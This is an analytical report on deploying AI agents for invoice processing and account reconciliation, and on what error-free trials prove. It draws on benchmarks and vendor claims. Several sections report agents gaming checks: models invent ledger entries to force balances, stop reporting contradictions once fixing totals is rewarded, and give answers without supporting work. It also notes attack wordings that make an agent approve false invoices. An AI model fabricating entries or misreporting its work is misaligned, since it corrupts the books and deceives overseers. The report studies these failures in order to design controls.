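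Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Ramp Launches Fraud Fighting, Bill Payment AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which a criminal sends a false invoice that looks like a real supplier's, and the victim pays into the criminal's account. If nobody ordered the goods, the three-way match stops the invoice. But if the criminal breaks into the packaging supplier's email and copies a real $1,200 invoice, changing only the bank account, the invoice passes the check because the order, receipt and price all match.

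The wholesaler's software compares the account on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record, finds a difference and sends the case to an employee. The employee phones the supplier on the number on file and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks. Even if the comparison failed and the agent posted the invoice, Thursday's payment would go to the real supplier's account on record. The agent can't change that account, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

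The remaining danger is that a busy clerk could trust an agent's note that "the supplier has updated its bank details" and edit the record without phoning the supplier. The case should therefore show the original email and require a second person to confirm the call before the supplier's record changes.

### How agents do in tests

The first errors occur when the document is read. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) tested a tool that extracted 94% of all fields correctly and 91% of line-item fields. At 94% accuracy, only 54% of invoices with ten fields would be completely correct if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in badly laid-out documents, so the share should be somewhat higher.

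A company could automatically accept only the fields the software is confident about, but the confidence has to be reliable. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) measured how many fields software could accept without review while keeping errors among them to 5% or less. With the models alone, the share was below 2% on two document collections, DocILE and FATURA. The best method, which combined several checks and two models, reached 28.1% on DocILE and 68.4% on FATURA. Because results differ so much between collections, a company can't assume that a vendor's result will hold for its own suppliers' invoices.

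Bookkeeping judgement is harder still. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accounting experts wrote and solved. The 26 data entry tasks involved posting or updating transactions, including supplier bills. The best model on these, Claude Fable 5, met 58.6% of the grading criteria. Each model attempted each of the 160 tasks eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right every time.

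These figures overstate how often an agent would fail on ordinary invoices, because the researchers chose material on which three earlier models had scored poorly. The kinds of failure are more informative. In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, most failures came from reasoning and none from misusing a tool. In one run, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. The agent misjudged what a document allowed, which is a good reason to keep approvals with people. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a smaller test of forty construction-finance tasks, also found that invoice coding and payment holds were among the hardest tasks for all three open-weight models it tested.

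Agents also handle unclear replies from other software badly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave 15 open-weight models 24 tasks, one of which was matching invoices before posting them. On the 12 tasks that changed something, the researchers also ran versions in which the first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous status:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 70 of 180 |
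| Ambiguous reply, but the change had gone through | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, and the change had not gone through | 14 of 180 |

In 235 of the 310 runs where an agent got an ambiguous reply, it neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried. Most agents seem to have carried on as if the change had worked. In invoice processing, this would more often leave a bill unposted than post it twice. A company can deal with both errors outside the agent by comparing each day's drafts with its postings and having the ledger reject repeated invoice numbers. The results cover all 12 tasks, and stronger models may do better.

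### What companies report

Most figures from live use come from vendors. Ramp's *AP just became autonomous* cites internal data from September 2025 showing that the company's agents got 85% of accounting fields right the first time. Customers accepted 90% of the agents' 90,000 approval recommendations, though some of that may be habit, as with other approvals. Ramp counts a bill as fraud caught if its agents flagged it and a user then deleted it. It reports more than $1 million in such bills but doesn't report how much fraud the agents missed.

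Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* describes an unnamed consumer products company that uses Deloitte's invoice agents. Deloitte reports that 92% of invoices go from receipt to approval or rejection without human interaction, and is aiming for nearly 99%. Processing time fell by 50% to 75%, and the company halved its invoice-processing staff. However, Deloitte says its own people review and verify the agent's recommendations, so it is unclear how much human checking the 92% figure excludes. Deloitte gives no error rate.

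The company in Deloitte's account moved from "low-touch" to "touchless" processing in one step. This is weak evidence against staging, because a rollout's success doesn't show that it was safe, and Deloitte had no comparison group.

*MADP* (2026) reports on a production system for invoices in which people can check and correct the output. Up to January 2026, the system handled 926 of 955 documents (97%) without falling back on another process. The study compares this favourably with the 85% to 95% accuracy of older systems, but the two figures measure different things, because a system can process an invoice from start to finish and still get the amount wrong. Microsoft says it tested its agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios against human reviewers, but publishes no results.

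There appears to be no public controlled trial comparing a staged rollout with an immediate one. The case for staging invoice agents therefore rests on the general argument about severity and reversibility, and on the errors agents make in tests. A company's own shadow run is better evidence for its case than any vendor's figures.

### Whether rule-bound work needs an agent

If a workflow's rules are explicit, ordinary software can apply them more cheaply and predictably than an agent. The World Economic Forum classes fully scripted work as automation, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks. A workflow contained enough for an agent to run safely might therefore not need an agent.

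This objection is right about several steps. A three-way match compares numbers, a search for duplicates is a database query, and a cap is a single rule, so a company has no reason to give these to a language model. It may also be able to remove a step, for example by asking large suppliers to send invoices as structured data, which would eliminate most extraction errors.

An agent is more useful for documents and cases that don't fit the rules. Zamp, a vendor with a commercial interest in the figure, says its clients expect 10% to 15% of their invoices to be exceptions, but that the real share is usually 30% to 40%. Its examples include a supplier that changes its invoice layout and a price that the contract allows but that falls outside the software's tolerance. For the wholesaler, that could mean a person has to deal with about 350 invoices a month instead of 125. Deloitte's client had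 already upgraded its accounting system and added scripted automation, but a single invoice could still take 30 minutes.

Combining a language model with simpler methods seems best for invoice processing. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) used this approach to extract data for scripted automation. Flexible pattern matching was about as accurate as the language model on fields such as addresses and phone numbers, and the model kept reformatting text despite instructions not to. A company could use the model to read unusual layouts, suggest ledger accounts and investigate failed matches, and use fixed rules to control what enters the ledger.

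This division makes the agent's job less contained than it appears, because the explicit rules don't cover exceptions. Stopping is sometimes the correct response to missing details, though Ramp presents it as an advantage that an agent fills them in where traditional automation would stop. If an invoice arrives without an order number and the agent links it to an open order for a similar amount, the invoice passes the match even if nobody ordered what it bills for. The wholesaler should treat any detail the agent infers as a suggestion and send that invoice to an employee, whatever its value. It should also give each type of exception its own stage, since an agent could post thousands of clean invoices correctly without having to resolve a missing order number.

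## Account reconciliation as a trial workflow

Account reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference between them. It involves no payments, so it avoids the most dangerous part of invoice processing. Its particular danger is that an agent can make the records match without finding out why they differed.

### A bank statement and a ledger

Suppose that at the end of July the wholesaler's bank statement shows $52,300, but its ledger shows $49,729 for the same account. The $2,571 difference has three causes:

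| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on July 31 | $52,300 | $49,729 |
| Payment in the ledger that the bank hasn't processed yet | −$1,800 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$35 |
| Supplier payment that the ledger shows twice | | +$806 |
| Corrected balance | $50,500 | $50,500 |

The $1,800 is a timing difference that needs no correction, because the bank will process the payment on August 2. The fee is real, so a clerk adds an entry for it. The wholesaler paid its packaging supplier $806 once but recorded the payment twice, so the clerk cancels the extra entry.

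An agent could propose matches between the two records, clear items (mark them as explained, which removes them from the list of open differences) or post adjustments such as the fee. The ratings below use the wholesaler's scales and assume that its software limits the agent to clearing $10,000 of items and posting $10,000 of adjustments between checks.

| Action | What changes | Severity and class | Rank | Sensible limit at first |
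|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a match | A suggestion in a worksheet | S1, R1 | 1 | Agent acts alone |
| Clear an item | The list of open differences | S2, R2 | 2 | Agent acts alone on small, exact matches, and staff check a sample |
| Post an adjustment | The ledger's balances | S2, R3, since most adjustments come just before the month closes | 3 | A person approves every entry |

Clearing an item changes no balance, but it can hide a problem, because staff investigate open items and may not look at a cleared one again for months. Suppose a fraudster also took $806 from the account. An agent could match that withdrawal to the duplicate ledger entry, and both problems would disappear from the list of open items.

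### Trials on past and current months

Reconciliation suits a trial because a company already has years of completed reconciliations to check an agent against. It can give the agent a past month's bank statement and the ledger as it stood before reconciliation, then compare the agent's work with what staff did. The agent can then reconcile current months in a shadow run, in parallel with staff. MGI Research's *How Should Enterprises Think About Finance AI Safety and Governance?* describes such parallel runs as becoming standard practice.

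A replay of a past month can go wrong if the agent finds the answers. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tested agents on synthetic Brazilian tax filings with planted errors. In the first version, one of the agents' files described the kinds of error, and agents opened it in most of the runs that the researchers audited. A company's archive contains similar clues, such as staff worksheets, later corrections and August emails about July's mistakes. The company has to remove these before the trial.

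A replay can also make the job too easy. On Hacker News, a founder describes testing models on a tax return the company had already prepared by hand. The founders had needed to find the invoices and work out any unusual circumstances, but the test gave the models both. A parallel run on a current month is more realistic because the agent has to deal with missing documents at the same time as staff do.

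Staff answers may be wrong too. The same founder says bookkeepers at a previous company made such serious errors that the company had to restate its accounts. As in the invoice trial, an accountant should therefore decide which answer was right in each disagreement.

The company should replay several consecutive months twice, first with the agent starting each month from the balances that staff approved, then with it starting from its own closing balances for the previous month. If the agent does much worse in the second trial, its errors are carrying over from month to month, which testing each month separately would not show.

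### Why a balanced total is a weak check

Suppose the agent can't explain the $2,571, so it posts that amount to the ledger as "miscellaneous income", the kind of unsupported entry accountants call a plug. The ledger now shows $52,300, the same as the bank, so an automatic comparison passes. But the income is fictional, the fee is still missing and July's profit is $2,606 too high.

A bank reconciliation can miss a misclassified entry because every ledger entry affects at least two accounts and the reconciliation tests only the cash account. If the agent records a $35 bank fee as office supplies, the cash balance is right but the expense is in the wrong account.

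Benchek and colleagues give a larger example, in which Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the costs that a law firm had paid on its clients' behalf. The firm's detailed record and its ledger both showed $0.00, but the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense when it should have recorded an asset. The model found the bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them. It took the matching zeros as evidence that the ledger needed no correction, and met only 11 of the task's 24 grading criteria.

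More checks help only if they cover the error. *Interlock* (2026) describes a payroll close in which one run by a small open model passed all 29 of the automated grader's checks. A separate audit found that the run had used a tax rate of 19.5% where the rules required 22%.

### How an error grows

The false $2,571 entry causes a new discrepancy on August 2, when the bank processes the $1,800 payment that the ledger already includes. The two records then differ by $1,800. If an agent posts another false entry to cover the difference, the records will agree for a second month.

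The supplier's account still shows an $806 overpayment because nobody cancelled the duplicate. If a clerk deducts $806 from the next payment, the supplier will be underpaid by that amount. Before July closed, a clerk could have corrected everything in a few minutes. By September, someone has to undo two false entries, pay the supplier, correct a closed month and tell anyone who relied on July's profit.

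Errors can also build up within a single task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early mistake, such as leaving out a filter, and then reuse the resulting table as though it were correct. Their later work can be consistent with the table and still be wrong. Agents also tend to patch the immediate problem instead of rechecking their original assumptions.

### AccountingBench

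In 2025 the research company Penrose tested whether agents could close a real software company's books month after month. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of financial data from the company, which had millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the balances produced by leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, with those of a human accountant.

According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, they were wrong by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve separate errors of 1% in the same direction would total only about 12%, so the later months were probably worse than the first. Penrose attributed this to compounding errors. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the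 source data, then struggled to correct the mistakes.

The models had nevertheless passed reconciliation checks along the way. Penrose explains, in passages quoted in a discussion on frontpage, that a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The models could also write Python programs, so a lack of tools for calculation doesn't explain the false entries.

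The design of the test may have encouraged this behaviour. If an agent can move on only when the difference is zero, a false entry gets it further than an honest report that it can't explain $2,571. A company whose software has the same rule creates the same incentive.

### How far the failures persist

The models tested in AccountingBench are now well over a year old, so the 15% figure doesn't estimate how current agents would do. Newer tests show better but still inconsistent work on single periods.

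Claude Fable 5 did best on the 61 reconciliation tasks in Benchek and colleagues' deliberately hard tests, meeting 59.4% of the criteria. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on 45 tasks of the kind that audit firms give to junior staff, including checking records against evidence and reconciling them. The best of eleven models passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 44% on all eight attempts. To pass, a document had to meet about ten selected criteria, so it could still contain other errors.

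The accounting software company DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including bank reconciliation and the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a best score of 77.3%. DualEntry has a commercial interest in showing that a general-purpose model isn't enough.

None of these tests requires an agent to keep a real company's books for a year, so they can't show whether the drift in AccountingBench has gone away. Ramp's own benchmark comes closer because it moves some of its fictional companies forward to later periods. ZenML's *Benchmarking and Optimizing AI Agents for Accounting Automation* (2026) reports that notes from an earlier close raised the agent's average score in the later period from 56.0% to 61.5%. The score rose from 0% to 100% on one insurance estimate because the notes described a procedure that still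 applied, but fell from 75% to 25% on a billing task because they included instructions for an old contract change. An agent's memory can therefore carry a mistake into the next month even when the opening balances are right.

The pressure to make totals agree also seems to persist, at least in smaller models. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for ledger entries and a balance sheet. Some sets contained a contradiction, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing a balance sheet. In one experiment, software showed the model where its balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, and the model could then revise its answer once.

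| Model | Change in correct balance sheets | Change in correctly reported contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up 30 to 33 percentage points | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | Down 13 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | | Down 17 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | | Down 52 points |

The feedback helped models fix their totals but made them less likely to report that the documents contradicted each other. The experiment included only 23 contradictory sets, so the smallest drop in reporting could easily be due to chance. The drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 is hard to dismiss as chance, but a stronger model might not react the same way.

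Current models still produce answers without supporting work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined how agents reached their answers on 97 tasks. Opus and Sonnet models skipped the work in roughly one run in eight, and a GPT Sol model did so in half. In most of these cases, the agent gave the expected final value, but that value appeared in nothing it had read or calculated. The study didn't measure how often agents invent ledger entries, but it is a good reason not to accept a correct-looking figure as evidence that an agent did the reconciliation.

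### Reconciliation agents in business

Products for this work already exist. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of agents for closing the books. One agent matches invoices between companies in the same group and proposes how to resolve discrepancies. The claim that this eliminates manual reconciliation comes from the product description, not from a measured result.

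Ramp sells Stack, a set of agents for accounting firms, and lets each firm decide where the agents act alone and where they stop for review. In Ramp's example, an agent posts a recurring monthly entry by itself but stops when a reconciliation reveals a discrepancy. This boundary is sensible because software can check a recurring entry against a fixed amount and account, but has no such reference for an unexplained discrepancy. Ramp also keeps a record of every action.

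Ramp says Stack outperformed every general-purpose model in an "independent" benchmark of more than 200 tasks. This appears to be the benchmark ZenML describes, which Ramp developed and used to decide which of Stack's skills to keep. Stack's lead may therefore be smaller on work that Ramp didn't use for tuning.

The evidence is better for accountants who use AI tools than for agents that work alone. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants at firms with AI-enabled bookkeeping software finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average. They also moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as quality checks and talking to clients, and the quality of the accounts didn't fall. The study supports letting software propose matches, but provides little evidence about letting an agent clear items or post adjustments without review.

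### Controls against false balancing

The accounting software should refuse a match unless the agent identifies the supporting documents, and should then check that the amount, date and other party agree. A document number alone isn't enough, because the agent may cite the wrong document. In one test by Tumpati and colleagues, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while showing the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. A company's search software could also narrow the choice before the agent proposes a match, but it would probably help less, because the researchers already knew which documents were relevant.

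A person should have to approve before an agent posts an adjustment without a source document or uses a catch-all account such as "miscellaneous". The agent also needs to be allowed to leave the work unfinished. If the wholesaler's agent finds only the timing difference, it should be able to report that $771 remains unexplained and stop.

The $771 remainder is the net effect of an $806 duplicate and a $35 fee. A remainder of $1 could result from two opposite errors of about $50,000 each, so staff should not judge a remainder by its size, and approval limits should apply to each item.

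Separate software should recalculate the balances from the entries, look for duplicates and repeat the matching rules every time, whether or not the agent calls it. In the first experiment by Theodoro and Theodoro, the agents had a rule-based checker available as a tool, yet in 38% to 42% of runs they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything. The researchers calculated that if the checker had always run and one agent's findings had been added, the average cost of missed errors and false alarms would have fallen from 9,140 to 5,073 reais. That figure is only suggestive, because the agents in these runs could read about the planted errors.

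Their later experiments give a stronger reason to rely on fixed rules. Adding an agent's findings to an improved rule-based checker caught nine more errors but raised 123 false alarms. The cheapest method used a model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, and the data came from synthetic companies, but the results support the division of labour suggested for invoices.

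**Samples of cleared items.** Staff will review the items that the agent couldn't match, but some errors will be among the items it cleared. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) used two models to match merchants' names to records, and sent uncertain cases to a review list. In 46 cases, the models wrongly agreed that there was no match and the system accepted their answer, so a person who reviewed only the list would have missed all of these errors. The wholesaler should check a random sample of cleared items, plus all large ones. It should also sample the items that the agent labelled as timing differences, and confirm that each one reaches the bank when expected.

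A person should close each month's books, and only after staff have checked the sample and reviewed every remaining difference. If the wholesaler closes July on August 5, a sample check on August 10 would find errors only after they have become harder to fix. In American public companies, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the accounts, and MGI Research says an AI system can prepare the analysis but can't take over that responsibility.

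The agent should then start August from the balances that the person approved, not from its own working files. Likewise, it should carry forward only notes that a person has approved. Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms* reports that Stack may suggest a change to its written procedures after finishing a job, and the accounting firm accepts or declines it. The reviewer should keep the steps and account names that will still apply next month, and remove old amounts, customer lists and one-off exceptions.

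## How much a successful trial proves

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices in a trial without an error. The company must then decide whether to let the agent post invoices on its own and whether to trust it with other systems. The error-free trial is useful evidence for the first decision, though weaker than it looks, and much weaker evidence for the second.

### What a clean record rules out

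An agent that makes mistakes can still be lucky. If its error rate is p and the cases are independent, its chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without an error. The rule of three finds the error rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

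p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 clean invoices, the limit is 0.3%. A company that handles 50,000 invoices a month could still get up to 150 wrong every month. Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines it for driverless cars. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test. The 0.3% limit also isn't the best estimate of the agent's error rate, which may be far lower.

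Many good agents will also fail a trial that requires a perfect record. An agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong has a 37% chance of a clean trial. The company could allow one error and extend the trial to about 1,580 invoices. A pass would support the same 0.3% limit, and this agent would have a 53% chance of passing. The company has to choose the rule before the trial starts.

### From tolerable loss to sample size

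Governance frameworks require evidence before an agent is promoted but rarely specify how much. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), for example, requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, but leaves engineers to choose both numbers. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the error rate a company can tolerate to calculate how many clean cases an agent needs. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes software for controlling agents.

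| Tolerable error rate | Clean cases needed in a row | Average approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The common rule of "ten clean approvals" can't exclude an error rate as high as 25.9%.

The last column is much higher because the count returns to zero whenever a reviewer rejects an action, and because it assumes an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit. An agent that errs only 0.5% of the time would need about 69 approvals to reach 59 in a row. But the reset also weakens the test. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt, and an agent that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually reach 59 in a row by luck if the company keeps letting it try.

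The tolerable error rate should come from the loss the company can accept:

tolerable error rate = monthly loss budget ÷ (cases per month × loss per error)

If the wholesaler handles 1,000 invoices a month, spends $12 correcting each wrong ledger account, and can accept $120 a month in corrections, it can tolerate ten errors a month, or 1%. The trial then needs about 300 invoices without an error, which is less than two weeks' work.

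### Rare, severe errors

The same calculation applies to time. To support a limit on how often errors happen, an agent has to work without an error for about three times the interval the company wants between errors. The wholesaler can accept a wrong ledger account every three days, so nine days without one are enough. If it could accept one misdirected $40,000 transfer every ten years, it would need 30 years without one.

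Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem with driverless cars. Demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per ten billion miles would take about 30 billion miles of driving without one. They conclude that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice, even with their method, which lets assessors count evidence from before the road tests.

Near misses can help a little in estimating the risk of failures that a trial didn't produce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest questions to a much larger deployment. The method can forecast failures that never occurred in the test, but the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of questions. A company could similarly treat a blocked attempt to edit bank details as evidence of risk, even though no harm followed.

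Taneja and Weber don't allow promotion for the worst actions. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them, including deployments, access changes and destructive commands, always need a person because a clean record doesn't make these actions recoverable.

For other actions, a cap on how often an agent performs them can take the place of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach for aircraft. A type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but it makes only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to predict a lifetime without failures. Certifiers can instead ask for confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, and then use those months as evidence for a larger fleet.

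Refunds can follow the same pattern. Suppose an agent has prepared 300 refunds without an error, so its error rate is probably below 1%. At 60 refunds a day, that means at most 0.6 errors a day on average. The expected loss is then at most $30 a day if refunds are capped at $50, or $300 if they are capped at $500. With the $500 cap, it would take 3,000 error-free refunds to bring the maximum expected loss down to $30, so cutting the cap to a tenth reduces that maximum as much as collecting ten times the evidence.

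A daily cap, such as the refund agent's $900 limit, is even more useful because it limits each day's losses however often the agent makes mistakes. Caps don't help when even the smallest possible action, such as making a stranger an administrator, is too harmful.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, that they resemble the agent's future work, and that someone notices every error, but none of these assumptions is quite true in business.

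Errors tend to come in groups. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 runs of a simulated telecom support agent, four for each of 114 tasks. No run broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations, but attempts at the same task aren't independent. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the limit to 2.6%. Similarly, an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may misread every invoice from that supplier. If 1,000 clean invoices come from 40 suppliers, the trial may show only that the agent mishandles fewer than about 7% of suppliers.

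Even the strongest models fail on some versions of an easy task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, with four closely related versions in each family. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries.

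The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. It scored higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Repeating a question it had already answered correctly therefore added little evidence.

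Testing different versions of each question revealed more. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had exactly one troublesome version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although they came from three different companies. A trial with three common invoice layouts could therefore miss a fourth that the agent always gets wrong, and a second model used to check the first might miss it too.

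These percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The questions also involved no tools. But 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, so a company that receives scanned invoices has more reason to worry than one that receives structured data.

Companies often give an agent the simplest cases first and send the exceptions to people. If 950 of the 1,000 invoices processed without error matched their purchase orders and 50 were exceptions, the upper limit on the error rate for exceptions is about 6%, not 0.3%. The trial should therefore count each type of case separately. A trial in March also doesn't test how the agent handles year-end work.

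**Missed errors.** If the checks find only some errors, the limit rises:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of errors found)

If checks find three-quarters of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.4% after 1,000 invoices with no known error. That would be 200 errors a month at the larger company. Checks of only the final result can miss a much larger share of errors. In 30 of the runs Huang examined, the agent broke policy by restoring a customer's phone line after seeing that the contract had ended. The benchmark scored 22 of these runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

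When a person approves each action, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work as well as the agent's. Taneja and Weber point out that the record measures the failure rate under review, while the company needs to know the rate without review. The company can plant errors to see how much the reviewer contributes. A shadow run has less of this problem because the company records the agent's answer before anyone acts on it.

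The company should also record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed fault. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

**New versions.** Zhao and colleagues treat a significantly updated car as having a new failure rate. An agent's failure rate can change even when its model doesn't. When Kelly and colleagues set GPT-6.2 Astra to reason less before answering, its score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that makes the same change to save money needs new evidence, which it can get by keeping its trial cases and rerunning them after every update. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for tracking the work of coding agents, would automatically demote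 an agent if a rerun gave worse results.

Suppose one wording in a million makes an agent approve a false invoice. The company might never see that wording in ordinary work, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that deliberate attacks can make such rare failures much more common. Processing ordinary invoices without error is no evidence that the agent can resist attacks, so the company has to test attacks separately and keep limits that hold even if one succeeds.

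### From contained work to wider deployment

A company that has had a good year with an invoice agent may want to let it pay suppliers or manage accounts. The argument for doing so runs:

1. The agent made few errors in contained work.
2. Its tools in the wider work will be as easy to use correctly.
3. The incentives, for the agent and for people who might exploit it, will be similar.
4. The wider work will be no more ambiguous.
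5. People will detect its errors as quickly.
6. Therefore it will do little harm in the wider work.

Processing more invoices without errors can support only premise 1. The other premises concern differences between the two jobs, and there is reason to doubt them because the features that make any contained workflow safe for a trial also make it unrepresentative.

New tools bring new side effects, and an agent can fail over small differences between tools it seems to understand. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes tests that reorder the fields in a tool's reply or change its date format without changing the meaning. The paper's measure of reliability covers how well agents handle such changes, how consistent they are, and whether they can tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, large gains in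 capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Those models are now several generations old, but a company still can't assume that a more capable agent will handle a new tool reliably.

Incentives change too. A thief has more reason to attack an agent that can make payments than an invoice agent that can't. The new task may also put a different kind of pressure on the agent. In the reconciliation trials, some models invented entries because they had to make the totals agree, which data entry doesn't require.

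The premise about ambiguity is probably the weakest. Deciding whether a customer deserves an exception may have no right answer, unlike matching an invoice to an order. In Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and order support, which is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 15%. But on tasks with confidential fields and planted documents, its violation rate was one in three.

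Detection usually gets slower as well. The next invoice match may catch a duplicate invoice, but an unnecessary administrator account may go unnoticed for months. When detection is slow, each error lasts longer and a clean record is weaker evidence that no errors occurred.

Some evidence can still carry over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for driverless cars in which 1,000 scenarios without a failure in one setting replace only about 120 in another, even though the second setting is easier. Adverse conditions occur in 9% of its scenarios, compared with 14% in the first. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a company moving from invoices to payments is entering a harder setting and should expect to replace fewer cases.

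A failed trial is better evidence of how an agent will handle harder work than a successful one. An agent that can't match invoices reliably is unlikely to be ready for work that also requires judgement. Starting with contained work is therefore a good way to reject agents, even if it can't show which of the remaining agents deserve more authority.

### The reply that the trial also tests the company

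A defender of staged deployment could reply that a trial tests the company's oversight as well as the agent. The company learns whether its logs are complete, whether reviewers notice errors, and how quickly someone can revoke a credential. The same staff and software will often supervise the next workflow. For example, a payment cap that worked on refunds will work on supplier payments if the same system enforces it, whatever the agent does.

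This is a good reply, and it makes the case for wider deployment depend less on predicting the agent's behaviour. However, a trial in which the agent makes no serious errors barely tests the controls, because the company doesn't find out whether it can catch an error, stop the agent and repair the damage. The company has to create those situations, for example by planting a false invoice, revoking the agent's access in the middle of a task, or restoring a record that the agent has changed.

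Controls can also fail to carry over from one system or interface to another. The three-way match has no equivalent for a request to change someone's permissions. A successful test of the cancellation window in Railway's dashboard would not have shown whether the API had one too. The company therefore has to repeat its drills in each new system, though it can do that before the agent has any authority there.

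### Experiments with different arrangements

Wider deployment often means several agents working together, and a few experiments compare ways to organise them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams built from the same model. In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

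The ordinary team had a manager agent and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, its programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The researchers then tried changes to the team, with around 30 runs for each model and arrangement. Across five Claude models, they estimated these gains over the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
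|---|---|
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, which could be chance |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the whole system had to achieve, before dividing up the work. Only the combination of the safety lead and the safety document worked reliably across models. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

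Much of the difference seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves problems to the others. Agents in the ordinary team tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared. The document hardly affected these behaviours, and appears to have helped by making individual decisions more cautious.

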